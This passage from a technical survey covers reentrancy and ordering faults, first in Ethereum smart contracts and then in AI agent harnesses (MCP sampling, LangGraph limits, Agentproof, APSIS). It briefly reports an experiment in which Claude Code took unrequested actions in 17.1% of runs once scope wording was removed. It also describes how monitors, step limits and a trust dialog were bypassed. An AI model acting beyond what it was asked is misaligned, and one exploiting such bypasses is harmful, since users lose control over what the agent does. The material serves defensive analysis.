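They judged 10 of the flagged runs to be legitimate, out of about 100 million runs. Using that total makes the rate of false alarms look better than it should, because nearly all runs contain no callback and the monitor could not have flagged them. The 10 runs are also only 0.3% of the 3,321 flagged runs, but 3,296 of those flagged runs were of the DAO contract alone.

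It's more informative to count contracts. The monitor flagged nine on the main Ethereum chain:

- Three were the DAO and two contracts connected with it.
- One was a wrapper for ether with a flaw much like the DAO's, which a security audit had found shortly before the theft.
- Two were deliberately vulnerable contracts for teaching.
- Three were harmless contracts from a company called Ambisafe, which account for nine of the ten legitimate runs.

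The Ambisafe contracts record who is calling, call one of their own functions and then erase the record. The inner function works only while the record exists, so no separate call can reproduce what it does. These runs still meet the definition of ECF, because a contract that calls itself makes no callback, but the monitor was slightly stricter than the definition. Grossman and colleagues point out that the same design with another contract in the middle would violate the definition itself.

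Importing the first period's history took 16 hours and 17 minutes without the monitor and 16 hours and 50 minutes with it, an overhead of 3.4%. The computer kept its data in memory and did not use the network. An ordinary node is slower without these advantages, so the monitor would probably add a smaller percentage to its running time. Memory use at the end was 17% higher with the monitor.

In this experiment the monitor only reported violations. It detects a violation after the outermost call has ended, so to prevent a theft it would have to make the EVM undo everything that call did. The experiment also covers a period, ending in 2017, when nobody was trying to evade such a monitor. It shows that very few contracts of that time needed callbacks that break ECF, which is the main thing to know before making a machine reject such callbacks.

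### What an algorithm can decide

A monitor can check runs only as they happen. To prove a contract ECF before its release, an analysis must cover all of its possible runs, and no algorithm can do this for every contract. This follows from Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide a non-trivial question about program behavior for every program in a full programming language.

It is more surprising that the question can be undecidable for a single finished run. Grossman and colleagues prove this with two contracts. Contract B does nothing except call A back. Contract A has one stored variable, $X$, which starts at 0, and it contains an arbitrary program $M$ that leaves $X$ alone:

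```
A(arg):
    if X == 0:
        X = 1
        if arg == 0:
            run M
            X = 2
        else:
            call B           # B calls A back
            if X != 2: X = 3
    else if X == 1:
        X = 2
```

Suppose somebody calls A with the argument 7. A sets $X$ to 1 and calls B, which calls A back. Because $X$ is now 1, the callback sets it to 2, and the run ends with $X = 2$. Without callbacks, a call with a non-zero argument always ends with $X = 3$, and $X$ never changes after that. The only other way to reach 2 is to call A with the argument 0, which works if $M$ stops. So the finished run is ECF exactly when $M$ stops, and no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program stops.

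On Ethereum, gas forces every run to end, so this proof applies to an idealised language, not literally to the EVM. It still shows why Grossman and colleagues preferred the stricter test on reads and writes. That test always gives an answer for a finished run, because the recorded steps can be reordered in only finitely many ways.

They also found that even the question about all runs is decidable for programs whose variables can take only finitely many values. This is difficult because callbacks can contain further callbacks without limit. However, if any run violates the stricter form of ECF, then so does a run of nesting depth 2, which consists of an outer call and callbacks that nothing interrupts.

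Suppose every depth-2 run can be reordered to remove its callbacks, and consider a run nested seven deep. Without the first five levels, the calls at level six and their callbacks at level seven form a depth-2 run. By assumption, this run has an equivalent without callbacks, and substituting it leaves a run six deep. Repeating this removes one level at a time until no callbacks remain. The assumption has to cover depth-2 runs that begin in half-updated states, because the calls at level six start while others are unfinished.

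A depth-2 run can still contain any number of callbacks in a row. But a checker can place each one before or after the outer call by tracking only which fields the outer call has touched so far and which fields the postponed callbacks have touched. This takes finite memory when the list of fields is fixed, so the checker can explore every case.

A contract's variables have finitely many values, but a single 256-bit integer has about $10^{77}$, which is too many to try. For real contracts, the useful part of the result is the limit on depth, which lets an analysis consider only one level of callbacks and still draw conclusions about callbacks at any depth.

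### Swapping and removing segments

*Taming callbacks for smart contract modularity* (2020), by the team that gave the $x$ example, presented the first static method for proving ECF. ECF is undecidable in general, even for programs without loops, so the method, though sound, may reject contracts that are ECF.

The tool decompiles the bytecode into a simpler form and separates it into functions. It then finds each instruction that calls outside code and divides the function there into a prefix $P$, which runs before the call, and a suffix $S$, which runs after it. Let $g$ be any function that an outsider might call back at that point. The tool tries to get $g$ out of the way in one of four ways:

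| Move | Condition |
|---|---|
| Swap $g$ with the prefix | $P; g$ has the same effect as $g; P$ |
| Remove $g$ after the prefix | $P; g$ has the same effect as $P$ |
| Swap $g$ with the suffix | $g; S$ has the same effect as $S; g$ |
| Remove $g$ before the suffix | $g; S$ has the same effect as $S$ |

For each condition, the tool uses an SMT solver to search for a starting state from which the two sides end differently. If the solver proves there is none, the move is valid for every state the contract could be in. If it finds one, the programmer can use that state to see what goes wrong. This check accounts for what the code calculates, so it allows the swap of $x + 1$ and $x + 5$ that the test on reads and writes forbids.

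A lock makes a callback removable because the callback fails and the EVM undoes it. In the version of `withdrawAll` that clears the credit first, the suffix is empty, so any callback can move past it. The faulty version allows none of the four moves. With the attacker's credit at 100 and the balance at 200, the prefix and an inner withdrawal together bring the balance down to 0. If the inner withdrawal comes first, no credit remains for the outer one, which never reaches its payment. If the tool deletes the inner withdrawal, the balance stays at 100. Moving it past the suffix also leaves 100, because the suffix clears the credit before the second withdrawal can use it. For a similar pair of contracts, the tool's documentation, *ECF static checker* by shellygr, says the tool should report the original withdrawal function and accept the reordered one.

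Several callbacks may arrive during the same outside call, and one can then block another from moving. Suppose $g_1$ can only move to the right and $g_2$ can only move to the left. If they arrive in the order $g_1, g_2$, they have to swap places, and the method fails if they cannot. The tool checks all pairs of functions for such conflicts, so the number of queries can grow with the square of the number of functions.

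When a function makes two outside calls, a callback could move back and forth between them forever, because it may be able to move only right from the first call and only left from the second. The tool avoids this by handling the calls one at a time, starting with the last. Once it has shown how to clear every callback from a call, it treats the code on both sides of that call as one continuous segment. Longer segments give the solver more code to use in its proofs. Starting with the last call also suits well-written contracts, which update their records before making outside calls.

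### Results on much-used contracts

Albert and colleagues took the 150 contracts with the most transactions on Ethereum up to the end of 2019. Their tool decompiled 132 of them. Of these, 38 made no outside calls, and the other 94 contained 386 functions that made at least one.

| Result | Functions | Share | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved ECF | 242 | 62.7% | 30 seconds |
| Flagged | 133 | 34.5% | 132 seconds |
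| Out of time | 11 | 2.8% | 1,240 seconds |

A proof for almost two thirds of the functions is a good result for a method that assumes nothing about the contracts on the other end of a call. The warnings are less reliable. Albert and colleagues manually reviewed the 115 of 133 flagged functions for which they had source code. Only 18 were real violations, all with buggy behaviour, so about 84% of the reviewed warnings were false.

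Of the false warnings, 56 concerned calls to contracts that, on inspection, cannot call back. The tool examines one contract at a time, so it has to assume that any other contract might call back. In one case from its documentation, the calls went to functions built into the EVM, which never make calls. Letting users mark such calls as harmless would remove these warnings, but the proof would then depend on the users being right. Another 30 warnings came from approximations in how the tool treats low-level code. The last 11 concerned functions for which the method could find no suitable reordering. The paper describes these functions as ECF in one place and as not ECF in another.

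Slither is the source-code tool that did best among conventional tools in the 2026 benchmark. The ECF tool's results differed from Slither's on 15 of 110 contracts. The ECF tool raised a false alarm on 11 of these, and Slither did on two. On the other two, Slither missed a real bug that the ECF tool found.

The proofs also depend on an easily overlooked condition. The tool treats `DELEGATECALL` like any other outside call, although the borrowed code runs on the caller's own storage. If a contract uses this instruction, someone must show separately that the borrowed code keeps to different storage. The same instruction led Securify to accept a vulnerable contract.

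### When a broken rule does no harm

ECF forbids callbacks from producing any new final state, even a harmless one. The DAO contract breaks this rule if it locks withdrawals but not deposits. Suppose a client's credit and the contract's balance are both 10. The client starts a withdrawal and deposits 5 before it finishes.

| Step | Client's credit | Contract's balance |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 |
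| Withdrawal pays out 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Callback deposits 5 | 15 | 5 |
| Withdrawal resumes and clears the credit | 0 | 5 |

Separate calls would end with both numbers at 0 if the deposit came first and at 5 if it came second. But the callback has done no damage if all that matters is whether the contract can pay what it owes.

Albert and colleagues therefore proposed relaxed ECF. The programmer defines an order on states, written $s \sqsupseteq s'$, which means that $s$ is at least as good as $s'$. A contract satisfies relaxed ECF if, for every run, some callback-free run from the same starting state ends in a state that is no better. For the DAO contract, $s \sqsupseteq s'$ holds if the credits and the lock are the same in both states and

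$$balance(s) \geq balance(s')$$

The run in the table passes. Making the deposit first and then withdrawing ends with the same credit, 0, and a lower balance.

The order has to fit the property that the programmer wants to prove. Here the property is solvency, meaning that the balance covers the sum of all credits. Let $s$ be the final state of a run with callbacks and $s'$ the matching callback-free state. If callback-free runs preserve solvency, then

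$$balance(s) - \sum credit(s) \;\geq\; balance(s') - \sum credit(s') \;\geq\; 0$$

so the run with callbacks preserves it too. The programmer proves solvency for runs without callbacks, and relaxed ECF extends the proof to all the others.

"At least as good" refers only to the chosen property. The client in the example has lost 5, which is partly why the contract is solvent. A programmer who cared about the client would need a different property, and the contract would fail it.

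Relaxing the rule can also invalidate the argument about depth. Albert and colleagues give a program in which every callback-free run ends with $x$ at 2 or 3, and every run with a single level of callbacks ends with $x$ at 2, 3 or 4. If larger values count as better, all of these runs pass. But a run with a callback inside a callback can end with $x$ at 0, which is worse than any callback-free result. The method excludes such cases by requiring every segment to be monotone, meaning that if it starts from a better state, it must be able to end in a better state. Under ordinary ECF, "better" means "equal", so the requirement holds automatically.

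The researchers tried relaxed ECF on the 11 functions for which the original method had found no reordering, and proved five of them correct for properties they had written themselves. Three others had properties that the tool's language could not express, and for the remaining three, the researchers could not show that the code was monotone.

Their other test was a contract from Origin, a company that had lost $7 million to attackers. The contract issued a token meant to be worth one dollar, backed by deposits of other dollar coins. When a deposit arrived, the contract shared out any interest earned, collected the coins, and then issued new tokens for them. The attackers used a callback to make it share out interest again after it had collected the coins but before it had issued the tokens. The contract counted the newly deposited coins as interest, then issued tokens for them as well.

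The repaired version keeps track of coins that have arrived but belong to nobody yet. It still permits callbacks and still isn't ECF, because the final exchange rate depends on which callbacks took place. With relaxed ECF, the tool proved that the contract never owes more tokens than it has coins. Slither and a newer version of Securify failed to show that this contract is safe. Slither flags any update that follows an outside call, and Securify timed out after running for hours.

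### Comparing two versions of a program

Programmers also use SMT solvers to show that two versions of a contract behave alike, which is easily confused with proving ECF. For example, hevm, a symbolic executor for EVM bytecode, has an equivalence check that runs two pieces of bytecode on the same unknown inputs and uses the solver to find an input on which they would end differently. If the search covers every path and finds no such input, the change between versions preserved the program's behaviour. This is useful after a compiler optimises the code or someone rewrites a function to use less gas.

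Equivalence checking compares the results of two programs, but it doesn't show that either is safe. For example, an optimised copy of the faulty `withdrawAll` is equivalent to the original, and an attacker can empty both. ECF instead compares different orders of the steps in one program.

Equivalence checking can miss a repair. Without callbacks, the faulty and repaired versions of `withdrawAll` both pay the client, lower the balance and clear the credit, so a comparison that assumed the payment never leads back into the contract would find no difference between them. A proof of ECF carries over from an old version to a new one only if the two also have the same stored values at every outside call, because a callback would read those values then.

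### Beyond blockchains

Grossman and colleagues suggest that ECF may also suit microservices, small programs that keep their own data and call each other over a network. They expected to apply it to microservices and to Amazon's Lambda service in later work. The proofs assume that only a program's own code can change its stored data, which holds for a microservice with a private database. They also assume that one call runs at a time, but many services handle several requests in parallel. The steps of those requests can get mixed together without any callback, so a proof of ECF would cover only part of the problem.

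ECF is harder to apply to a service's effects on the outside world. On Ethereum, a second payment changes the contract's balance, so comparing final states reveals it. But if a callback makes a service send the same e-mail twice and the service keeps no record of what it sends, its final state is the same as if it had sent it once, so ECF can't be used to distinguish the two runs.

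## How a tool call can be re-entered before it finishes

Outside code can re-enter a smart contract only at an outgoing call, and an analyst can find those calls in the bytecode. An AI agent's tool call can similarly be re-entered where, before finishing, it runs a language model that can request more tools. These points are harder to find because the harness sends a request and waits for a result whether or not the tool calls a model.

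### Tools that call models

A tool's own code may call a model, for example to summarise a document or tidy up a result. If the model can only return text, this can't cause re-entry. Re-entry is possible when the code also gives the model tools and runs the calls it requests, and those tools include the original tool or another that uses the same records.

The tool may also be a complete agent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this "agent-as-tool" pattern. The tool call starts a separate agent with its own prompt, tools and context, and the parent treats that agent as a black box. In the guide's example, a research agent hands work to a coding agent that has a sandbox and a test runner. A sub-agent with only those tools cannot call back into the parent's other tools. The shop's second agent was dangerous because it could also request refunds.

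Some frameworks routinely nest agent calls. In *Harness as a Language* (2026), the model writes code instead of individual tool calls, and that code can include `invoke`, the function that starts an agent. In *LACUNA* (2026), the model's code can also contain smaller agent calls, each with its own task, and the code written for those can contain more. No one can predict how deep the nesting will go, so LACUNA counts the depth during the run. Developers can set a cap, beyond which calls fail, or leave the depth unlimited.

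### Sampling in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting AI applications (clients) to programs that supply tools (servers). A feature called sampling lets a server request a reply from the client's model while the server is still working on a tool call. This is a callback in the same sense as on Ethereum, because control returns to the client before the client's call has ended. Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026) describes these model calls as "nested" inside other server features.

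A server can attach tool definitions to its sampling request. The model then replies with tool calls, the server runs them and sends another request with the results, and this repeats until the model gives a final answer. The server need not have registered these tools with the client. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person be able to refuse each sampling request and that both sides limit the number of rounds.

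The Model Context Protocol (2026) release candidate of May 2026 deprecated sampling, and the final version of 28 July kept that decision. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement, new software should not use sampling, but the feature will work for at least another twelve months. The protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) register lists the first version released on or after 28 July 2027 as the earliest that may remove it.

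The July version also changed how a server requests anything from the client during a call. Previously, the server could send its request while the original call stayed open. Now it must end the call with an "input required" result containing its questions and, optionally, a string of saved state. The client collects the answers, then resends the original call with the answers and any saved state. Old-style sampling requests fail on connections that use the new version, and the Model Context Protocol documentation for Python shows the resulting error, that there is no "back-channel" to the client.

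This technically removes the callback, because no call is open while the model runs. But the user's operation is still unfinished, and other calls can arrive before the retry. Körbächer (2026), in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, explains that the server's code used to pause in the middle and now starts "from the top" on each retry. Any step before the question will therefore run twice unless the code uses the saved state to skip it. If the client never retries, a server that changed its records before asking is left with a half-finished update, which Ethereum's virtual machine would have undone.

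A client could also send the same retry twice. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* recommends tying the saved state to one user and one request and giving it a short expiry time. It warns that these measures don't guarantee single use, so a server that must accept a saved state only once has to enforce that itself. If the shop's refund tool paused for confirmation and didn't enforce single use, two retries could pay $80 each on one approval. The loss would be the same as from the nested refund, but an analysis that looked only for nested calls would miss the problem.

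The TypeScript guide, Model Context Protocol's *Sampling*, recommends that developers who give up sampling call a model provider directly from the tool instead. The nested model call still happens inside the tool's own code, but the client can no longer see it or ask the user to approve it.

### Pan's account of "tool reentrancy"

Tian Pan, a software engineer, applied the idea of reentrancy to agents' tools in April 2026, in a post called *Tool Reentrancy Is the Bug Class Your Function-Calling Layer Doesn't Know Exists*. It begins with an agent that crashes on a simple question after 25 tool calls. From the log, the agent seems confused, because it keeps choosing the same few tools in slightly different orders. In fact it is in a cycle:

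```
tool A starts
    A calls the model, which chooses tool B
        tool B starts
            B calls the model to format its output
                the model chooses tool A again
```

The log lists these calls one below the other, as if the agent had picked A, then B, then A. Pan gives two reasons. Some tracing software loses the link between an inner call and the tool that made it. Other software keeps the link but uses a layout suited to shallow trees, so the deeper calls run off the side of the screen.

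Harnesses also have no place to record whether a tool can safely be re-entered. In ordinary programming, programmers can document this for each function, and some locks count repeated entries by the same thread. An agent's harness usually runs the second call to a tool as if it were the first, which can do damage if the first call still has a database transaction open or a file half written.

Pan distinguishes reentrancy from recursion, in which an agent splits up a task and gives the parts to copies of itself. Pan considers recursion fine if the tree of calls is well formed and has a limit, and reserves the word "reentrancy" for calls that a tool was not built to accept. Under the broader definition used for contracts, recursion that returns to an unfinished tool is also reentrancy, and what matters is whether the nesting property holds. Limiting the tree doesn't ensure that, because even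 in a very small tree, two copies of an agent that share one approval can use it twice.

The post proposes five remedies:

- Before running a tool, the harness looks through the unfinished calls above it for the same tool with the same arguments.
- If it finds a repeat that it can't justify, it returns an error that describes the cycle, so that the model can try another plan.
- The harness limits the depth of nesting separately from the number of turns. One agent might get thirty turns and a depth of three, and another three turns and a depth of ten.
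- The author of each tool declares whether it may be re-entered, and the default is that it may not.
- Developers view the calls as a graph, in which a cycle is easy to see.

Comparing arguments would stop the double refund in the shop, because the inner and outer calls have the same order and amount. It would miss an inner refund for a slightly different amount, or a call to another tool that uses the same approval. Pan acknowledges that an agent can return to the same situation with different arguments, and that catching this requires a better detector.

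Marking a tool "may not be re-entered" is much like putting a lock on a contract function, and it has the same weakness as the lock at GMX, which did not cover the vault. Marking the refund tool would still leave the approval exposed to every other tool that can use it.

The depth limit reduces resource use but does little to enforce the nesting property, since the double refund needs only one call inside another. Violations of the stricter form of ECF also occur at depth 2, so a limit of three would still allow them.

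Pan's post is an engineer's argument and contains no measurements. It describes the typical case as a request that gives the right answer at three or four times the expected cost, but doesn't show how often this happens. The opening story seems to be an illustration. The agent supposedly answered in 400 milliseconds, but *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) measured an average of 1.7 seconds between successive tool calls. At that rate, 25 calls in a row would take about 40 seconds. The cycle itself is plausible, because it needs only two tools that call a model and can reach each other.

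### What a step limit catches

The error in Pan's story comes from LangGraph, LangChain's library for building agents as graphs of steps. LangGraph stops a run after a set number of "super-steps". In each super-step, the scheduler runs every step that is due, in parallel if there are several. The post gives the default limit as 25, which LangChain still lists for the JavaScript version. In Python, according to LangChain, the default rose to 10,000 in version 1.0.6 and has been 10,007 since version 1.1.4.

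The limit doesn't count tool calls. A developer on LangChain's forum, nirgi, in *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, reported a run with 17 model calls and 60 tool calls that stayed under a limit of 50. Another user worked out why from the source code. Each model call takes one super-step, and so does each round of tool calls, however many run in parallel. In the simplest kind of agent, every model call except the last leads to a round of tools, and starting the run takes one more step. A run with $N$ model calls therefore uses

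$$1 + N + (N - 1) = 2N$$

super-steps. By this formula, 17 model calls use 34. A limit of 25 allows 12 model calls, and a limit of 10,007 allows 5,003.

A limit of 25 works well for stopping an agent that loops within a single run, but it can also stop a long run that is doing useful work. LangChain's help page for the error, *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT*, says that an infinite loop is often the cause but that complex graphs can reach the limit naturally, and it advises raising the limit in that case. Pan warns that teams often raise the limit without checking for a cycle, so any cycle runs for longer.

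Nested calls can bypass the limit. If a tool's code calls a model, the call happens within the super-step that runs the tool, so the outer count doesn't rise. If the tool starts another LangGraph agent, the new run has its own count. Pan cites users of DeepAgents, a related library, whose sub-agents stopped at 25 steps even though the parent's limit was 50. A cycle that goes one level deeper each time might use only a few steps per level and never reach any level's limit.

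The shop's double refund would also finish long before step 25, and stopping the run afterwards would not bring the money back.

Other harnesses count in a similar way. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) compares three, which stop after 40 rounds, 40 turns and 25 super-steps respectively. Unlike LACUNA's cap, none of these limits restricts how deeply calls may nest.

### When the world changes after the check

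A time-of-check to time-of-use fault occurs when a program checks a condition, the condition changes, and the program then acts on the old result. Suppose the shop's refund tool finds the manager's approval and then waits for the second agent to draft a notice. If the manager withdraws the approval during the wait, the tool still pays the refund.

This resembles the double refund, except that someone outside the chain of calls makes the change. A lock on the refund tool would stop the inner refund but wouldn't prevent the manager from changing the record.

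Lilienthal and Hong published the first study of such faults in AI agents in August 2025. They started from AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in simulated banking, Slack, travel and office systems. They removed the tasks about malicious instructions and those with fewer than two tool calls, which left 66. They read the correct sequence of calls for each task and labelled 56 as vulnerable, because an early call read something that had to stay unchanged for a later call to be correct. This standard is broad, since many ordinary tasks involve reading something before acting on it.

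The paper tests three defences. The first rewrites the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. The second uses GPT-4o to read the descriptions of every pair of tools and label the pairs that could form a risky check and use. A monitor then halts the agent before it completes such a pair. The third, tool fusing, combines a risky pair into a single tool so that the model doesn't run between the check and the use.

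| Defence | What they measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting requests | Tasks with vulnerable plans | 55 | 53 |
| Fusing tools, in Slack tasks | Average time between check and use | 1.70 s | 0.07 s |
| All three together | Executed runs with a vulnerability | 12% | 8% |
| All three together | Average time between check and use | 1.77 s | 0.08 s |

The drop from 12% to 8% is small. If the percentages refer to all 66 tasks, vulnerable runs fell from about eight to five. The paper doesn't explain why only 12% of executed runs were vulnerable when 55 of the 66 plans were. The monitor caught 25% of the vulnerable cases in the reference sequences and 14% in the agent's own plans. Lilienthal and Hong attribute the misses to the monitor's reliance on tool descriptions, whereas the human labelers also considered the user's request and the agent's plan.

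Fusing the tools had a much larger effect, cutting the time available to an attacker by about 95%. Another program can still change a file or a calendar in the remaining 0.08 seconds, so Lilienthal and Hong overstate the protection when they call the fused operation atomic, meaning that nothing can come between its parts. The model also can't read the result of the check before the action follows, so fusing suits only cases where ordinary code can decide whether to go ahead.

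### When the check asks the wrong question

In a confused-deputy fault, a program uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Suppose the shop's harness checks that the agent may issue refunds and that the order has an unused approval, but not who is asking. Another customer who knows the order number could then persuade the agent to send the $80 to the wrong card, even though the approval is real and up to date and no call has interrupted another. The harness also needs to check who is making the request, and some researchers try to guarantee this with a programming language's type system.

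The three hazards affect the ordering and nesting properties differently:

| Hazard | In the shop | Ordering property | Nesting property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reentrancy | An inner refund uses the approval that the outer refund has already checked | Holds | Broken |
| Time of check to time of use | The manager withdraws the approval after the check | Holds, but the answer is out of date | Holds |
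| Confused deputy | The harness doesn't check who is asking | Holds, but the check is incomplete | Holds |

Proving both properties would therefore leave two of the hazards in place. To rule out the manager's case, the check's result would also have to stay true until the payment. For the confused deputy, someone has to decide what the check should test, and analyzing the order of calls can't determine that.

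### How little research there is

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, July 2026) surveys 39 papers and sorts them into 17 categories. Only two of the papers are about time-of-check to time-of-use faults. One is *Mind the Gap*, and the other found the same problem in ten open-source browser agents, which can act on a web page that has changed since they planned the action. No category covers reentrancy, but this is only weak evidence that nobody has studied it, because the search terms Rashidi lists do not include the word.

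The survey covers related problems elsewhere under other names. Rashidi groups the two papers with work on permissions that stay valid too long. PORTICO, for example, gives an agent a permission for one part of a task and withdraws it when that part ends. SEAgent treats one agent's misuse of another's authority as a confused-deputy problem.

The survey also describes an experiment on agents that do more than the user asked. When researchers removed the prompt sentence stating what the agent was allowed to do, Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. The agent had permission for all of these actions, so a permission check alone would not have blocked them.

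Rashidi compares CVE-2025-59536, a flaw in early versions of Claude Code, to a time-of-check to time-of-use fault. When a user opened an untrusted project, those versions could run the project's code before the user had accepted a dialog asking whether to trust it. The code could run before the check was complete, so nothing had to change after the check. This makes the flaw a failure of the ordering property. Classifying it correctly matters because an analyst looking for an ordering failure searches for a path to the privileged action that bypasses the dialog.

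## Checking an agent's program before it runs

An analyst looking for a path that bypasses a check needs a description of every path the program can take. A contract's bytecode provides one. An agent has no direct equivalent, because a model chooses many of its steps during the run, but some parts of the agent exist beforehand. *Agents as Software* (2026) lists prompts, tool descriptions, policies, memory settings and workflow structure. The tools' code also exists in advance, although its owner may keep it private. If the model writes a plan or a program before acting, other software can check that text first.

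### Turning a workflow into a graph

Many developers set the main steps of an agent's work in advance instead of letting the model decide the whole order. An e-mail agent might always classify a message, draft a reply, wait for a person's approval and then send the reply. The model writes the reply and may choose between branches, but it can only move between steps that the developer has connected.

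Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, treat such a workflow as a graph and check it before release. Their tool reads workflows from four frameworks, which store them in different ways:

- LangGraph keeps an explicit list of steps and connections.
- CrewAI keeps a list of tasks, whose order depends on a setting and on which tasks use each other's results.
- AutoGen arranges agents in a group chat, so the graph shows who can speak after whom.
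- Google's Agent Development Kit nests agents inside sequences, parallel groups and loops, which Agentproof flattens into one graph.

Each node gets one of eight types, including tool, language model, router (a step that picks a branch) and human. A tool node also lists the tools it can run. Six structural checks then look for steps that lead nowhere, exits that no path reaches, loops with no way out, routers with unconditional exits, tool nodes that list no tools, and workflows without a human step.

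Extracting a model from an agent's program automatically saves the work of writing one by hand. A hand-written model of an eight-node e-mail workflow took about 60 lines for SPIN, a standard verification program. In *AgentSPEX* (2026), developers write the workflow in a structured text file, so a checker has less to extract, but the paper demonstrates verification on only one module.

### A five-node example

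Suppose the shop rebuilds its refund agent as a workflow in which every refund needs a manager's approval:

```
start    -> router
router   -> approval    # customer wants a refund
router   -> end         # nothing to refund
approval -> refund      # manager agrees
approval -> end         # manager refuses
refund   -> end
```

Agentproof can test whether every path to a sensitive tool goes through a person. It deletes the human nodes and looks for a remaining path from the start to the tool. Without `approval`, the start leads only to `router` and `end`, so every path to the refund tool in the full graph goes through the manager.

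Suppose a developer connects `router` directly to `refund`, to pay price differences on exchanges. After the deletion, the path from `start` through `router` to `refund` remains, and Agentproof reports it. This tests the ordering property, with the human step as the authorisation check, but it doesn't check whether the manager agreed. If the developer instead swapped the two connections that leave `approval`, so that a refusal led to the refund, the workflow would still pass.

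The test also doesn't check that each refund has its own approval. If the developer removes the direct connection but adds one from `refund` back to itself, to retry when the payment service is slow, one approval can lead to two payments. The workflow still passes because deleting `approval` makes the refund tool unreachable.

Agentproof's second method, which checks policies about the order of events, can catch this. The policy `refund -> F approval` requires an approval between one refund and the next. Agentproof turns the policy into an automaton, a simple machine whose state changes as events occur. The automaton starts in "idle". A refund moves it to "waiting", and an approval moves it back. A second refund during "waiting" moves it permanently to "violated".

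The tool then explores the graph and the automaton together. It searches through pairs $(v, q)$, where $v$ is a step in the workflow and $q$ is the automaton's state on arrival there. If the graph connects $v$ to $u$, the search can move

$$(v, q) \;\to\; (u,\; \delta(q, \sigma(v)))$$

where $\sigma(v)$ is the event at step $v$ and $\delta$ gives the automaton's next state. With five steps and three states there are at most 15 pairs. In the workflow with the retry, the search finds this path:

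```
(start, idle) -> (router, idle) -> (approval, idle)
    -> (refund, idle) -> (refund, waiting) -> (end, violated)
```

The two methods catch different mistakes:

| Workflow | Deletion test | Policy `refund -> F approval` |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Passes | Passes |
| With a direct connection to the refund | Fails | Passes |
| With a retry of the refund | Passes | Fails |

The policy misses the direct connection because a single refund leaves the automaton in "waiting", and that state is not a violation even if the run ends there. One of the paper's own policies, `deploy -> F approve`, has the same weakness. It is labeled "deploy approval" but allows a first deployment that nobody has approved. The policy language cannot directly express "no refund before an approval" because it has no operators for past events and its "until" form cannot contain a negation.

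A workflow that passes both methods has a separate approval for every refund on every path. But the graph doesn't record which order an approval was for, and it represents each tool as a single step. The shop's double refund happens entirely inside the `refund` node, so the original workflow passes both methods and still allows it.

### What Agentproof found

Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof on 18 workflows they had written themselves, each with 5 to 12 nodes. Five had structural defects and ten broke a policy requiring human approval, which the paper reports as 27% and 55%. The researchers deliberately included typical mistakes in the workflows and warn that these figures are not base rates for real systems.

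The 55% also comes from a weaker check than the deletion test, since it only tests whether a workflow has any human step. The paper reports a precision of 0.75 for this check, with one false alarm, which implies three clear hits. The other six workflows must then be the ones the researchers call arguable, where the task may be too low-risk to need a person.

The analysis is fast. The structural checks took about 105 milliseconds on artificial graphs of 5,000 nodes, and the combined search needed at most 24 pairs on any of the 18 workflows.

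Xavier and colleagues prove that their methods miss no violation in the graph, though they raise some false alarms because the search assumes that a run can take any branch. The proof depends on the graph being correct, and the extractors were tested on 27 simple examples, not on real projects. The LangGraph extractor treats a step as human if its name contains "human". It would classify a real approval step called `manager_review` as a language model, causing a false alarm. It could also classify an automatic step called `humanize_reply` as human, and the deletion test might then pass an unsafe workflow. Some frameworks also let a program change its own workflow during a run, after which the proof no longer applies.

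### Bugs that the graph's shape doesn't show

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, collected 861 problem reports from 13 frameworks and attributed 783 to flaws in the workflow itself. Only about a quarter of these were visible from the steps and connections in the workflow graph. The rest depended on details such as whether a step can start without one of its inputs, or what happens when two steps write to the same shared data at once.

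Their analyser, APSIS, records these details alongside the graph and describes known bugs as Horn clauses, the "if–then" statements that eThor also uses. Unlike eThor's clauses, which describe the whole program, those in APSIS describe only twelve groups of bugs, so a workflow that matches none of them may still have another kind of flaw.

The team tested APSIS on 135 faulty workflows and their repaired versions. It found 84% of the bugs, and 91% of its warnings were correct. Using only the patterns that concern the graph's shape, it found 50% of the bugs. Three language models (GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4) did about as well at finding bugs, flagging 77% to 88% of the faulty workflows, but they also flagged 49% to 67% of the repaired ones, compared with 8% for APSIS.

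APSIS also found 36 previously unknown bugs in open-source projects, all of which the maintainers confirmed or fixed. One was an ordering failure in which a Microsoft Agent Framework workflow returned the final revision without sending it to the reviewer.

### What a tool's code can do

A workflow graph gives a tool's name but not its behaviour. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, Brown University, 2026) analyses the code of tools to find their possible effects, such as writing a file or sending data over the network. In one example, a tool is described as writing text to a file, but its code also sends the length of the text to an outside service. A company working on secret code might not want even the length to leave its network.

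The analysis follows data through the code from the tool's inputs to library functions whose effects the researchers have labelled. It produces a short summary called a synopsis. For the file tool, the synopsis shows that the text can affect both a file and the network. Before each tool call, the client program compares the synopsis with the user's policy and can refuse the call.

By itself, this analysis is too cautious. The file's location is usually an input known only at the call, so the analysis must assume that the tool could write anywhere. If a policy permitted writing only in the project folder, the client would always refuse the call. The researchers therefore ask the tool's developer to wrap each effect in a small sandbox that checks the actual location during the call. A second analysis confirms that the code reaches every effect through a sandbox and cannot alter the sandbox's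 settings. This proves an ordering property inside the tool, namely that the check always comes before access to the file.

When a tool runs on somebody else's server, the client can't analyse its code. Instead, the server's operator would run the analysis and send the client the synopsis, and special hardware would attest that the server is running the code that was analysed. The prototype doesn't include this attestation.

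Adam and colleagues compared four kinds of protection in three scenarios, each with a harmless and a harmful version:

| Protection | Harmless versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One sandbox around the whole server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
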